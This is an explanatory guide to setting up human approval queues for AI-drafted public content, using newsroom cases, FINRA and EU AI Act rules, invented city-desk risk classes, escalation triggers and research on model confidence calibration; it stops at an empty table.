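# Approval Queues for AI-Drafted Public Content: When to Escalate, How Fast to Respond and How Much Reviewers Can Check

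## What an approval queue is and how one works

An approval queue is a list of AI drafts or AI classifications waiting for a person, the reviewer, to approve, edit, reject or escalate them. Organisations set one up when they let an AI system write or label material for the public but want a person to take responsibility for each item before it appears. People often call this arrangement "human in the loop", but that phrase also covers a manager who looks briefly at monthly statistics, whereas an approval queue requires someone to decide on each item.

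Newsrooms offer many examples. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, compared the public documents of three outlets and found that Reuters journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication and that the BBC makes human review mandatory. Such policies and guidelines record what an outlet has promised, which may differ from what its staff do. The Plain Dealer in Cleveland gives AI more of the work by having it draft whole articles, and a note under each one tells readers that staff reviewed it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries and found that people in almost every newsroom still regarded human oversight as the main safeguard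 on AI-generated content.

### One item, from draft to correction

In an invented example, a city information desk answers residents' questions in public and posts notices about matters such as roadworks and opening hours. Its AI system drafts 240 replies and notices in an eight-hour day, or 30 an hour. Three reviewers work through them, averaging 4 minutes per draft. Of the drafts, 5%, or 12 a day, are flawed, meaning that they contain an error too serious for the desk to publish them unchanged.

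In one of the twelve, a resident asks on the city's page whether the recycling centre is open on Monday, a public holiday. The AI system finds the centre's web page and drafts a friendly reply saying that it is open from eight to four, the ordinary Monday hours. The draft is fluent and agrees with its source, but it is wrong because the holiday closure was posted in a separate notice that the system did not retrieve.

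Automatic checks come first. Some apply fixed rules, such as testing that every link works and every telephone number matches the city's directory. Others use a second AI model to compare the draft with its source. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* describes a long chain of such checks that Mediahuis, a Belgian publisher of about 25 titles, is experimenting with. One AI agent writes the story, others check it for legal and factual problems, and a human then reviews and publishes it. A check can also focus on a single risk. ClearDraft, a product in which the newspaper publisher News UK has invested, scans text for patterns of legal risk so that in-house lawyers can spend their time on complicated cases. The praise for it reported in Willix's *News UK calls investment in AI legal clearance platform* comes from the investor and the founders,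 so it is not evidence of how many legal problems the software finds.

Even a crude check can help if it targets a known fault. At Fjell-Ljom, a small newspaper in Røros, Norway, editors asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, and several times it included quotations although the minutes contained none. The newspaper's editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, wrote in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026) that adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem, but she gave no figures. Her newsroom prefers fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules are sufficient.

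These automatic checks don't stop the recycling reply because they can only find a disagreement with something they have access to. The link works, and a second model finds that the draft agrees with the web page.

Escalation means sending an item for closer review, either from the AI system to a reviewer or from a reviewer to someone with more expertise or authority. An escalation trigger is a stated condition that causes this. For instance, the desk might send every draft that mentions a legal deadline to a lawyer. The recycling reply meets no such condition, so it joins the ordinary queue.

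Each item waits in the queue for a reviewer's decision. A response-time target, which many organisations call a service-level target, sets how quickly reviewers must decide a stated share of items, such as nine in ten within an hour. An expiry rule determines what happens to an item still undecided when its target time passes. The desk could hold the item, hand it to a supervisor, drop it or publish it anyway. If the desk publishes undecided items, it puts out content that no person has approved, even if its policy requires approval.

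Handling time is the time a reviewer spends on one item, excluding the wait, and it starts when she opens the item. She has the resident's question, the draft and a link to the web page. If she compares the draft with the page, she will approve it after a real check made in good faith. She will edit or reject the reply if she remembers the holiday and looks for a notice. The errors she catches therefore depend partly on which sources she thinks to consult, and nothing in the draft indicates which ones she needs.

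Suppose she approves the reply. It goes out, and the desk records who approved it and when. On Monday the resident finds a locked gate and complains. The desk corrects the reply, tells the resident, and searches its records for other replies that drew on the same web page. It may also add a rule that sends every draft about opening hours in a holiday week to closer review. The number of corrections understates how many errors reviewers miss, because the desk hears only about errors that someone notices and reports.

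### Drafts and labels, before publication and after

The recycling reply sat in a queue for drafts, where the reviewer judges whether a text is fit to publish. A draft can have many kinds of fault, such as a false statement, a missing fact, an offensive tone, or a true statement that does not answer the resident's question. The reviewer can correct the text as well as reject it.

In a queue for classifications, a reviewer confirms or overturns a label that an AI system has given to some material, such as "abusive" or "spam". The material is often written by a person. The trade publication Press Gazette runs such a check on its own articles and photographs. Before publication, software called MadeByHumans scans them for signs that an AI system produced them. If it flags an item, an editor has to override the flag before the item can appear, and the software keeps a record of the checks. Press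 Gazette describes the product favourably, but it developed the product in a joint venture and owns half of it, so it has a commercial interest in promoting it.

The two kinds of queue let different errors through. At a desk that reviews every draft, a person sees each flawed draft and could catch it. A queue built from flags holds only what the software flagged, so editors can release an article that was flagged wrongly, but they never get to review an AI-written article that the software missed. Much of the work in platform moderation is judging labels, so findings from it should be applied with some caution to a desk that reviews drafts.

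Review can happen before or after publication. Approval before publication holds each item until someone has decided on it, which delays publication. With review after publication, the item appears at once and a reviewer looks at it later, so readers may see an error first. This later review is often a spot check, in which reviewers examine a random sample instead of every item. A spot check gives an estimate of how many published items are flawed, but it doesn't catch the flawed items outside the sample.

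Some organisations focus on evaluating the system before they release it. The Guardian's Storylines tool reads the headlines of the latest 200 articles on a topic, picks out three running stories and writes a short subtitle for each. According to Digiday's *Why The Guardian’s first reader-facing AI product isn’t a chatbot*, 20 senior editors reviewed sets of at least ten outputs over two weeks, and the paper's data scientists used their comments to adjust the model. The Guardian then ran the tool on only ten topic pages, and it can switch the tool off. Digiday does not report whether an editor approves each box of links. The editors' review assessed the tool in general, which is easier to defend for three subtitles than for a reply that a resident will act on.

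### The Norwegian newsrooms

The fullest recent account of working approval queues for public text comes from Norway. In September 2023 VG, the country's largest newspaper, published an AI-written summary that falsely claimed someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. A photographer had taken pictures of him as a Viking, and the model got one word wrong. VG's sports editor apologized. Newsrooms kept the summaries but had a person check them before publication, according to Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*.

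Its author, Christoph Trattner, is a professor of information science at the University of Bergen, where he directs a research centre for media technology. He later asked three Norwegian news organisations what the human check costs them, and published their answers in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026). He discloses that he has ties to all three. Schibsted Media, which owns VG, and the regional daily Bergens Tidende are partners in his centre and help fund it, and he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom. The figures come from people inside the organisations, and none of them had measured the cost of a check.

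VG publishes roughly 200 new articles a day. For each one, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions and, depending on the newsroom, an editor may too. Cost alone justifies putting the model's check first, since its time costs less than a journalist's.

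One in six is the second model's rejection rate, which could differ a good deal from the first model's error rate. The second model may have rejected sound suggestions and passed bad ones, and only a person who examined samples of both the rejected and the passed suggestions could tell how often.

Bergens Tidende relies on two people. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, which AI may not write for now. When a story is finished, the AI system writes a short version of it. The reporter checks that version, and then an editor checks it too. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor (a different Vold from the one at Fjell-Ljom), gave Trattner these estimates:

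| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Editor checks it afterwards | A minute or two |
| Reporter writes a short version by hand | Three to five minutes |

These are one editor's estimates, not measurements. The reporter clearly seems to save time, but whether the newsroom does depends on whether the editor's time is counted. At the slow end, the two checks together take about four minutes, as long as writing the piece. If an editor would have read a human-written version anyway, the editor's time can be left out of the comparison, and the newsroom saves time too.

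The development editor also guessed that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it leaves out what the reporter thinks is most important. He wrote that invented facts almost never turn up and that, as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. Many of the fixes concern style, so the one-in-ten figure is not comparable to the city desk's rate of flawed drafts. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in the source) are surprisingly common in AI-generated content in general, whereas the editor was describing one narrow task. To explain the difference, Trattner suggests that the narrow task may produce fewer errors and that a reporter who knows the story may spot them faster, but he says he cannot separate the two effects.

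His main conclusion is that checking is quick for whoever did the original work. The reporter already knows the right answer and only has to notice where the short version departs from it, while someone who did not do the work must first find out what a right answer would look like. Trattner compares the newspaper with a survey by researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University, in which 1,150 US employees reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but was not. He concedes that the two are not directly comparable, since the employees were describing longer documents and reporting on themselves. The difference in length could account for much of the gap. Still, his explanation is plausible, and it matters to anyone who hopes to apply the Norwegian times elsewhere.

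The city desk's reviewers did not write the web pages, the holiday notice or the council decision behind a draft. They have four minutes to read the draft, open the source and sometimes look for a second source that the AI system missed. A desk that wanted checks to take less work might send each draft to the department that wrote the underlying page, if someone there was free to answer within the hour.

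### How queues fail

Queues fail in two ways: reviewers approve items without checking them, or items wait too long.

The first failure is rubber-stamping, or approving items without examining them enough to find their flaws. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and good drafts strengthen it. *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, retells Trattner's hypothetical example of an editor who reads AI summaries all day, finds no error for a month and begins to skim. On the Bergens Tidende estimate, a reporter with one story a day would see a short version that needed fixing about once every two working weeks. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute how easy it is not to open the citations attached to an AI text. Tiredness can also lead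 to rubber-stamping. Scroll, an Indian news outlet, has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review because close reading was wearing them out.

The second failure, replying too late, is easier to see. A correct reply about Monday's opening hours is worthless on Tuesday, and a notice about a burst water main loses most of its value within hours. Utilisation is the share of available reviewer time that incoming work takes up, and it gives a first indication of the risk of delay. At the city desk, 30 drafts an hour at 4 minutes each need 120 minutes of review, and three reviewers have 180 minutes between them, so utilisation is two thirds. On average they keep up, but drafts that arrive in bursts will still have to wait.

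A team under pressure can clear its backlog by checking drafts less carefully, but it then publishes more errors. If the three reviewers cut their handling time to one minute, the waiting list almost disappears, but twelve flawed drafts still arrive every day and the catch rate, the share of flawed drafts that reviewers correct or reject, falls. At a catch rate of 75%, they publish three of the twelve flawed drafts. At 25%, they publish nine. The desk's time records would show only that the team was faster, because an approval is recorded the same way whether or not the reviewer read the draft carefully. To check how carefully reviewers are reading, a manager can deliberately place a known error, called a seeded error, in the queue, see whether the reviewer stops it, and remove it before publication.

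## Deciding which content a person must approve

An organisation can have a person approve every item before publication, or only certain classes of item. It can also publish first and have reviewers check a sample, or correct errors only when someone reports them. Most organisations need more than one of these methods, because a storm warning and a notice about a book sale carry different risks even if the same AI system drafts both.

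Approving everything is the easiest policy to explain, but it takes the most time. The city desk's reviewers spend 960 minutes a day on 240 drafts. If they catch 75% of the twelve flawed ones, they stop nine errors, at a cost of about 107 minutes each. In general, if a check takes *t* minutes, a share *p* of drafts is flawed and reviewers catch a share *c* of those, then

review time per error stopped = *t* / (*p* × *c*)

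For the city desk this is 4 / (0.05 × 0.75), or about 107 minutes. Spending that long is clearly worthwhile to stop the city from publishing a wrong evacuation route, but harder to justify for a wrong book sale starting time. The formula also leaves out the harm caused by delay, which makes prior approval less attractive for urgent items.

### Four questions about each class

**How bad would an error be?** The worst plausible error is a better guide than the usual one. Most mistakes in a notice about tap water would be harmless, but one that led residents to drink contaminated water could make many of them ill.

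**Can the organisation undo an error?** The desk can correct a web page in a minute, but it can't restore a resident's missed chance to appeal. Correction also depends on somebody noticing the error. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi point out that traders quickly spot false information in financial news, while an error in political or investigative reporting may stay hidden for months or years. Correcting after publication therefore works best where readers can recognise a mistake and have a reason to report it, though some may already have acted on it.

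The number of people who will see an item is one factor in deciding whether a person must approve it, because a mistake on the city's home page misleads more people than the same mistake in one reply. Counting the readers of each AI draft separately can understate a mistake's reach. If the system answers forty residents from the same outdated web page, the forty replies together reach as many people as a small public notice.

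Prior approval achieves little unless a particular person has the time to check the content and the authority to reject it. An organisation that cannot name such a person should find one before it lets the AI system draft anything risky.

The first three answers should not be averaged, because severity alone can be enough to require approval. A reply about one family's housing benefit has a single reader, but an error in it could cause that family to lose its home, so a person must approve it.

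### Where the law requires a person

Rules limit this choice for some organisations. The strictest discussed here is *2210. Communications with the Public* (Rule 2210), from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. The rule requires a principal, who is a qualified and registered supervisor, to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is any written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must record who approved each communication and the date.

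Even this rule sorts content into classes. Firms can more flexibly supervise posts on interactive online forums and material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products. A firm may also skip prior review of some material that goes only to institutional investors if it trains its staff, checks that they follow its procedures and keeps evidence of both.

FINRA now wants to extend that approach to retail communications. *Regulatory Notice 26-14*, published on 9 July 2026, proposed that each firm write its own procedures for deciding which categories need a principal's prior approval. One of FINRA's reasons is the speed and volume of AI-generated communications. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, but firms should follow the existing rule until a change takes effect.

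The proposal lists eight factors for a firm to consider. Several would be useful outside finance, including the complexity of the subject, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, whether it makes a recommendation, how the firm distributes it, and whether earlier reviews found problems with that kind of material. Considering earlier reviews allows a firm to revise its classes as it learns where errors occur.

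A FINRA proposal shows that a regulator can accept later review without expecting errors to be close to zero. Firms must currently file fund advertisements containing performance rankings or comparisons created by the fund company at least ten business days before using them. Between 2023 and 2025, about 13% of these filings (176 of 1,315) broke the rules. FINRA calls that rate relatively low and proposes to let firms file within ten business days after first use instead. The 13% is not a benchmark for other organisations, because a breach of FINRA's standards is different from a flawed draft at the city desk.

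#### The EU AI Act: review the text or label it

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act lets an organisation publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest without human review, provided that it discloses the AI's role. It need not disclose this if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or legal entity holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

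This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, did not postpone it. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines of 20 July that the extension to 2 December 2026 covers only the duty of AI system providers to put machine-readable marks on their output (Article 50(2)), and only for systems on the market before August. A text that an AI system wrote in July needs a label if the organisation publishes it unreviewed in September.

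If the city desk were in the EU, many of its drafts would fall under Article 50(4). The Commission counts public administration and public services among matters of public interest, and gives a weather institute's storm warning on social media as an example. It is less clear whether a recycling centre's opening hours qualify, since the Commission also describes matters of public interest as meriting public debate or scrutiny. A cautious city would assume they do. A private e-mail to one resident is outside the rule because the city has not published it.

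The Commission defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or body actually exercises the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spelling checks, automated review, cursory approval and merely having an editorial policy do not count. One of the Commission's examples of inadequate review is an article that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human checks the grammar.

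A desk whose reviewers approve drafts without checking them could therefore lose the exemption while believing that it complies. The reviewer who compared the recycling reply with the city's web page probably did enough, even though the reply was wrong, because the exemption requires a real check but not a successful one.

The exemption no longer applies if an AI system substantively changes a text after the reviewer has approved it. A desk that uses AI to translate approved notices or shorten them for social media should have a person review the new version too.

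The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how organisations can show that they reviewed content. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Media companies that already work under editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that identifies whoever holds editorial responsibility, gives contact details, and describes the staff and procedures they use to review content before publication. They must also make the contact details public.

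The final Code does not require a record of each review. JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* reports that an earlier draft would have required organisations relying on the exemption to keep logs with the reviewer's identity and the date of approval. Dropping the logs saves work, but a general description of procedures is weak evidence that anyone checked a particular text. The city desk already records who approved each item and when, and would be wise to continue.

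In its regularly updated list, the European Commission (2026) names 192 signatories to the labelling part of the Code, including Barcelona Provincial Council and several news sites. Organisations that don't sign must show that they comply in another way, and the authorities may ask them for more information. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

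#### The Digital Services Act: a person behind each complaint decision

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires human involvement at a later stage. A platform may let software remove a post or suspend an account without anyone reviewing the case first. If the user complains through the platform's own complaints system, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This may not require a reviewer to approve each decision, since staff can supervise a process without examining every case in full.

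The duty falls on the platform, so the city desk does not take it on by posting there. The approach also suits classifications better than drafts, because a user whose post disappears usually knows about it and has a reason to object, while a resident who reads a false notice may never learn that it was false.

### What publishers have chosen

Publishers' policies show where organisations draw the line when they have more freedom. None of the publishers below has reported a catch rate.

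Reuters and the BBC both require a journalist's check but use AI for different tasks. Reuters uses it to process company press releases and financial data and can publish some alerts within six to eight seconds. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi write that the volume of alerts does not prevent editors from checking them before publication, but they don't report how long a check takes. In a few seconds, an editor could perhaps compare one or two figures with a press release. That may be enough for an earnings alert but would be far too little for most public notices.

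At the BBC, one tool turns existing articles into bullet points and another rewrites local stories in the house style, which takes about half an hour by hand. The journalist reviewing the AI version can compare it with the finished story it was based on. The BBC also puts a "How we used AI" label on the reviewed content.

The Plain Dealer mostly limits its AI-written articles to short, simple stories from three suburban counties. An editor reviews each draft and returns it to the reporter for a final check. As at Bergens Tidende, one of the two checkers already knows the story, which should help. But the reporters covering those counties must file four stories a day. One staff member told The Spokesman-Review that the AI stories had minimal guardrails despite claims of thorough editing. The Plain Dealer's editor, Chris Quinn, disputed this and said that a reporter and an editor review every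 story. Both could be right, since two people can review a story without checking it carefully.

Business Insider used a different criterion when it began a month-long pilot of AI-generated articles in December 2025. The subjects ranged from chief executives' obituaries to politics briefs and lottery jackpots. Its editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told TheWrap (*After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, 2026) that these were quick stories to which further reporting would not necessarily add much value. That is a sensible way to save reporters' time, but it is a poor guide to risk. An editor can check a jackpot figure in seconds, while an obituary of someone who is still alive would be a serious error even in a short article.

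TheWrap reports that human editors oversee the pilot but does not specify whether one of them approves each article. An editor "can modify" some AI-drafted newsletters, which consist mostly of links, before they go out. A policy should be more precise, because an editor who can change a draft may still not read it. The New York Times avoids the question for articles by not letting AI write them, although it allows AI to help with tasks such as suggesting headlines for search engines.

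### The Politico arbitration

A lack of editorial review at Politico led to a formal ruling. The union contract, which staff ratified in 2024, required that AI used in newsgathering have human oversight and comply with the newsroom's ethical standards. The company also had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs.

The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries produced running coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers that cited the work of Politico's journalists. On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of both products had broken the contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico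 had placed the summaries prominently on its home page without human editing and had left factual errors uncorrected. He also found that the reports contained glaring errors and had no editorial review.

NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) announced that, after months of talks over a remedy, Politico had agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the summaries. Both accounts come from the union that won the case, so they give its view of the errors and of what the ruling means.

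The arbitrator enforced a contract, and his ruling creates no general duty to review AI text. He also limited his criticism to AI "as used in these instances". The case can still help someone sort content into classes. The summaries covered major political events and appeared where many readers would see them. According to the union, Politico also produced them outside its normal content system, so the usual editorial checks did not apply. Judged on reach and accountability alone, they belonged in a class that needs approval before publication.

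### Three risk classes for the city desk

The city desk can sort its 240 daily drafts by subject. The figures below are invented, but they add up to the desk's 960 minutes of review and twelve flawed drafts a day.

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical subjects | Safety warnings, benefits, legal deadlines | Opening hours, roadworks, fees | Book sales, concerts, club meetings |
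| Worst plausible error | Injury, or loss of money or rights | A wasted trip or a small cost | Mild inconvenience |
| Drafts a day | 24 | 120 | 96 |
| Handling time per draft | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Flawed drafts a day | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Review | Approval by a reviewer who knows the subject | Approval by any reviewer | Spot check after publication |

Suppose reviewers catch 75% of the flawed drafts in every class. Approving all the high-risk drafts takes 240 minutes a day and stops 1.5 errors on average, or 160 minutes for each error. The figures for low-risk drafts are the same. The desk should still treat the two classes differently, because an error about a safety warning does far more harm than one about a concert. Stopping a medium-risk error takes only 80 minutes, so prior approval is easy to justify for that class even though the harm is usually modest.

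If reviewers spot-check twelve of the 96 low-risk items a day, the work takes 30 minutes instead of 240. But the desk then publishes both of the day's flawed low-risk drafts, whereas with full approval it would publish one every other day. The city should use its own figures to decide whether saving 210 minutes of staff time a day justifies the additional errors. Until it has measured them, it should keep requiring approval for low-risk drafts too.

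An EU city that moved to spot checks would also have to label the low-risk items that count as public-interest text, since no one would have reviewed them before publication. A concert listing might not count, but labelling all low-risk items would be simpler than deciding case by case.

The recycling reply belongs in the medium class because the harm was small but the desk could not undo the resident's wasted trip. A draft's class should depend on its subject, not on how confident the AI system is or how well the draft reads, since the recycling reply was fluent and wrong. If a draft covers more than one subject, it should take the class of the riskiest one. For example, a notice about a street concert that also announces a road closure is medium risk, but if it tells residents how to reach the hospital during the closure, it is high risk.

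## Setting escalation triggers for ambiguous cases

A draft's subject sets its ordinary level of review, but some drafts in every class are harder to judge or more likely to be wrong. Escalation triggers should catch these drafts at both steps, from the AI system to a reviewer and from the reviewer to a specialist such as the city's lawyer. If a trigger fails at the first step, the public may see a draft that nobody has read, and if one fails at the second, a reviewer decides a question she isn't equipped to answer.

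An AI system's admission that it can't answer is different from an escalation. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, separates a verdict of "indeterminate", which may be a task's correct result, from the decision to send a finished result to a human. At the city desk, "We cannot yet confirm Monday's hours" may be accurate and fit to publish, while a confident "open from eight to four" may need review.

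### Fixed rules

A fixed rule escalates every item that has a stated feature. Five subjects deserve rules at most public desks because errors about them can do harm that a correction won't undo. The city desk might use these:

| Subject | Escalate if the draft... | Send to | A case the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named people | names a private person, or links anyone to a crime, illness or death | Senior reviewer | "The owner of the bakery on Mill Street" |
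| Health | tells people what is safe to eat, drink or touch | Public health officer | A notice that a contaminated pool has reopened |
| Law | gives a deadline, a right or a penalty | City lawyer | The housing office's hours, sent to someone whose eviction hearing is on Friday |
| Elections | mentions voting, candidates or polling places | Elections office | A notice closing a school on the day it serves as a polling station |
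| Minors | names or describes someone under 18 | Senior reviewer | Swimming results that don't give the swimmers' ages |

Fixed rules are predictable, don't depend on a model recognising its own mistakes, and let a manager see why an item went to the lawyer. But a rule checks only for features that someone thought of in advance, and a risky draft can easily lack them, as the last column shows. Applying the rules to the resident's question as well as the draft would help. The resident with the eviction hearing probably mentioned the hearing in the question, even though the reply did not.

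Rules can also escalate too many stories. A rule covering every named person would have sent VG's false summary about Erling Haaland to an editor, along with almost every other sports story. A narrower rule covering named people and violence would have caught the same summary while sending editors far fewer stories. The desk should hesitate to drop a rule just because it rarely finds an error, since some rules exist to prevent rare but serious harm.

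### Missing sources

Software can easily escalate a draft if a claim has no source, a link doesn't open or a page is older than a set limit. The recycling reply would have passed all three checks, but it lacked a second source, the holiday notice.

To catch that kind of error, the desk can list the sources that each type of draft requires. A reply about opening hours might need both the centre's ordinary page and the current closure notices. If the system's record shows that it did not retrieve both, the draft goes to closer review. This check would have stopped the recycling reply, but someone has to maintain the lists, which can include only known sources. Contradictory sources should also trigger escalation.

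More evidence will not settle every unclear case. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the vendor Zefr, had language models judge whether posts and videos broke moderation rules in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Besides "yes" and "no", a model could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the rule's definition was unclear. The researchers propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with unclear definitions to improve the guidelines. The city desk would have a similar problem with its rules if residents asked it to recommend a plumber and the city had no policy on recommendations. Someone with authority would need to make a policy, or reviewers would keep escalating the same question.

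Inconclusive answers made up less than 5% of the data, but the models misjudged 10% to 20% of the videos. A desk that relied on its AI system to flag ambiguous cases would therefore miss many errors.

### The model's stated confidence

An AI system can also give a probability that its draft is correct, and the desk could review only the drafts with low scores. These probabilities can be used without adjustment only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the drafts scored at 90% are correct.

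Recent tests suggest that this varies greatly between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for each answer and the probability that it was correct. It used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

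Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so a desk has to test the model it uses.

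A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, but a public notice may contain ten claims, one of them false, and confidence in a whole notice is harder to define. These results are therefore evidence that stated confidence can mislead, but weaker evidence of how badly it would mislead a city desk.

Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for a review queue that relies on low confidence scores to send hard drafts to a reviewer. Confidence scores from small models may be almost useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in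 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal states contain much better information about accuracy than the confidence they state, but a desk that rents a commercial model usually can't access those states.

Scores can put drafts in a useful order even when their percentages are wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving open mathematical conjectures and then attempt 87 of them. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which means a randomly chosen success would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had given all 87 problems at least an even chance, and research mathematics is very different from municipal notices. Still, the result shows why a desk should separate the ranking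 from the percentages. It can sort drafts into bands by score, have reviewers count the flawed drafts in each band, and base its decisions on those counts.

### Disagreement between drafts or between models

The desk can generate a reply to the same question several times and check whether the answers differ, instead of asking the model how sure it is. Researchers often measure this variation with semantic entropy, grouping the answers by meaning and calculating how evenly they are spread across the groups. If ten drafts all say that the recycling centre is open, the entropy is zero. If five say it is open and five say it is closed, the entropy is one bit, the maximum for two groups.

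Comparing repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In a pilot test for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small language model answered each question ten times, and for about 12% of its hallucinations all ten answers were identical. The recycling reply would probably contain the same mistake in every draft, because each draft would rely on the same incomplete page.

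How well semantic entropy works overall depends on the test. *BEACON* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, against 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combined 31 signals. The combined detector's developers ran this comparison on their own benchmark, so it may favor their method. Still, 0.595 is little better than guessing, so semantic entropy alone is a poor basis for deciding which drafts can skip human review.

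The desk could instead compare drafts from different models, or use one model to check another, as VG does. This avoids errors that only one model makes, but models share many errors. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

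Escalation, however, uses disagreement differently from voting. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so escalating every question on which any model dissented would have missed errors on at most 1.6% of them. But a single mistaken model would also send a correct answer to review. Using two models instead of 15 would produce fewer needless escalations but miss more shared errors.

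Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to look at a draft, but agreement is weak evidence that the draft is sound, particularly if they all read the same source.

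### Reviewers' doubt and disagreement

The triggers for the second step depend partly on how people use them. A reviewer should be able to choose "unsure" as easily as "approve", and say whether she lacks a source, expertise or authority. If the desk judges her only by how many items she finishes, she has a reason to guess. Reviewers may also escalate routine items to avoid responsibility, so a supervisor should look at the reasons they give and tell them which cases they could have decided themselves.

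Reviewers also have to notice a problem before they can doubt a draft. The reviewer who approved the recycling reply had no doubts because the draft matched its source. For some high-risk drafts, the desk might ask two reviewers to decide without seeing each other's decisions, and escalate if they disagree. This doubles the review time, and two reviewers who check the same incomplete page may still make the same mistake.

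When reviewers often disagree about one type of item, the guidance may be unclear. If half the reviewers allow the desk to name a business that caused a burst pipe and half do not, a written rule would settle all such cases at once, so the lawyer would not have to answer each one separately.

### When a review is worth its cost

The signals described so far indicate how likely a draft is to be flawed. To decide whether to review it, the desk also needs to know the cost of a review and how much good it would do. Let *p* be the chance that the draft is flawed, *c* the catch rate, *H* the harm from publishing a flawed draft and *R* the cost of a review.

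If the desk publishes the draft without review, the expected harm is *pH*. If it reviews the draft, it pays *R* and still misses a share 1 − *c* of the flaws, so the expected cost is *R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H*. Review is cheaper when

*R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H* < *pH*, which simplifies to *p* × *c* × *H* > *R*.

Dividing by *cH* gives the threshold: review the draft if *p* > *R* / (*cH*).

Suppose a review costs $2, which would pay for four minutes at $30 an hour. A flawed draft does $200 of harm, and reviewers catch 70% of the flawed drafts they see. The threshold is 2 / (0.7 × 200), or about 1.4%. In an invented set of 1,000 drafts, the desk has sorted the items by score and counted the flaws in each band:

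| Predicted risk | Drafts | Flawed | Share flawed | Cost of reviewing the band | Flawed drafts stopped | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
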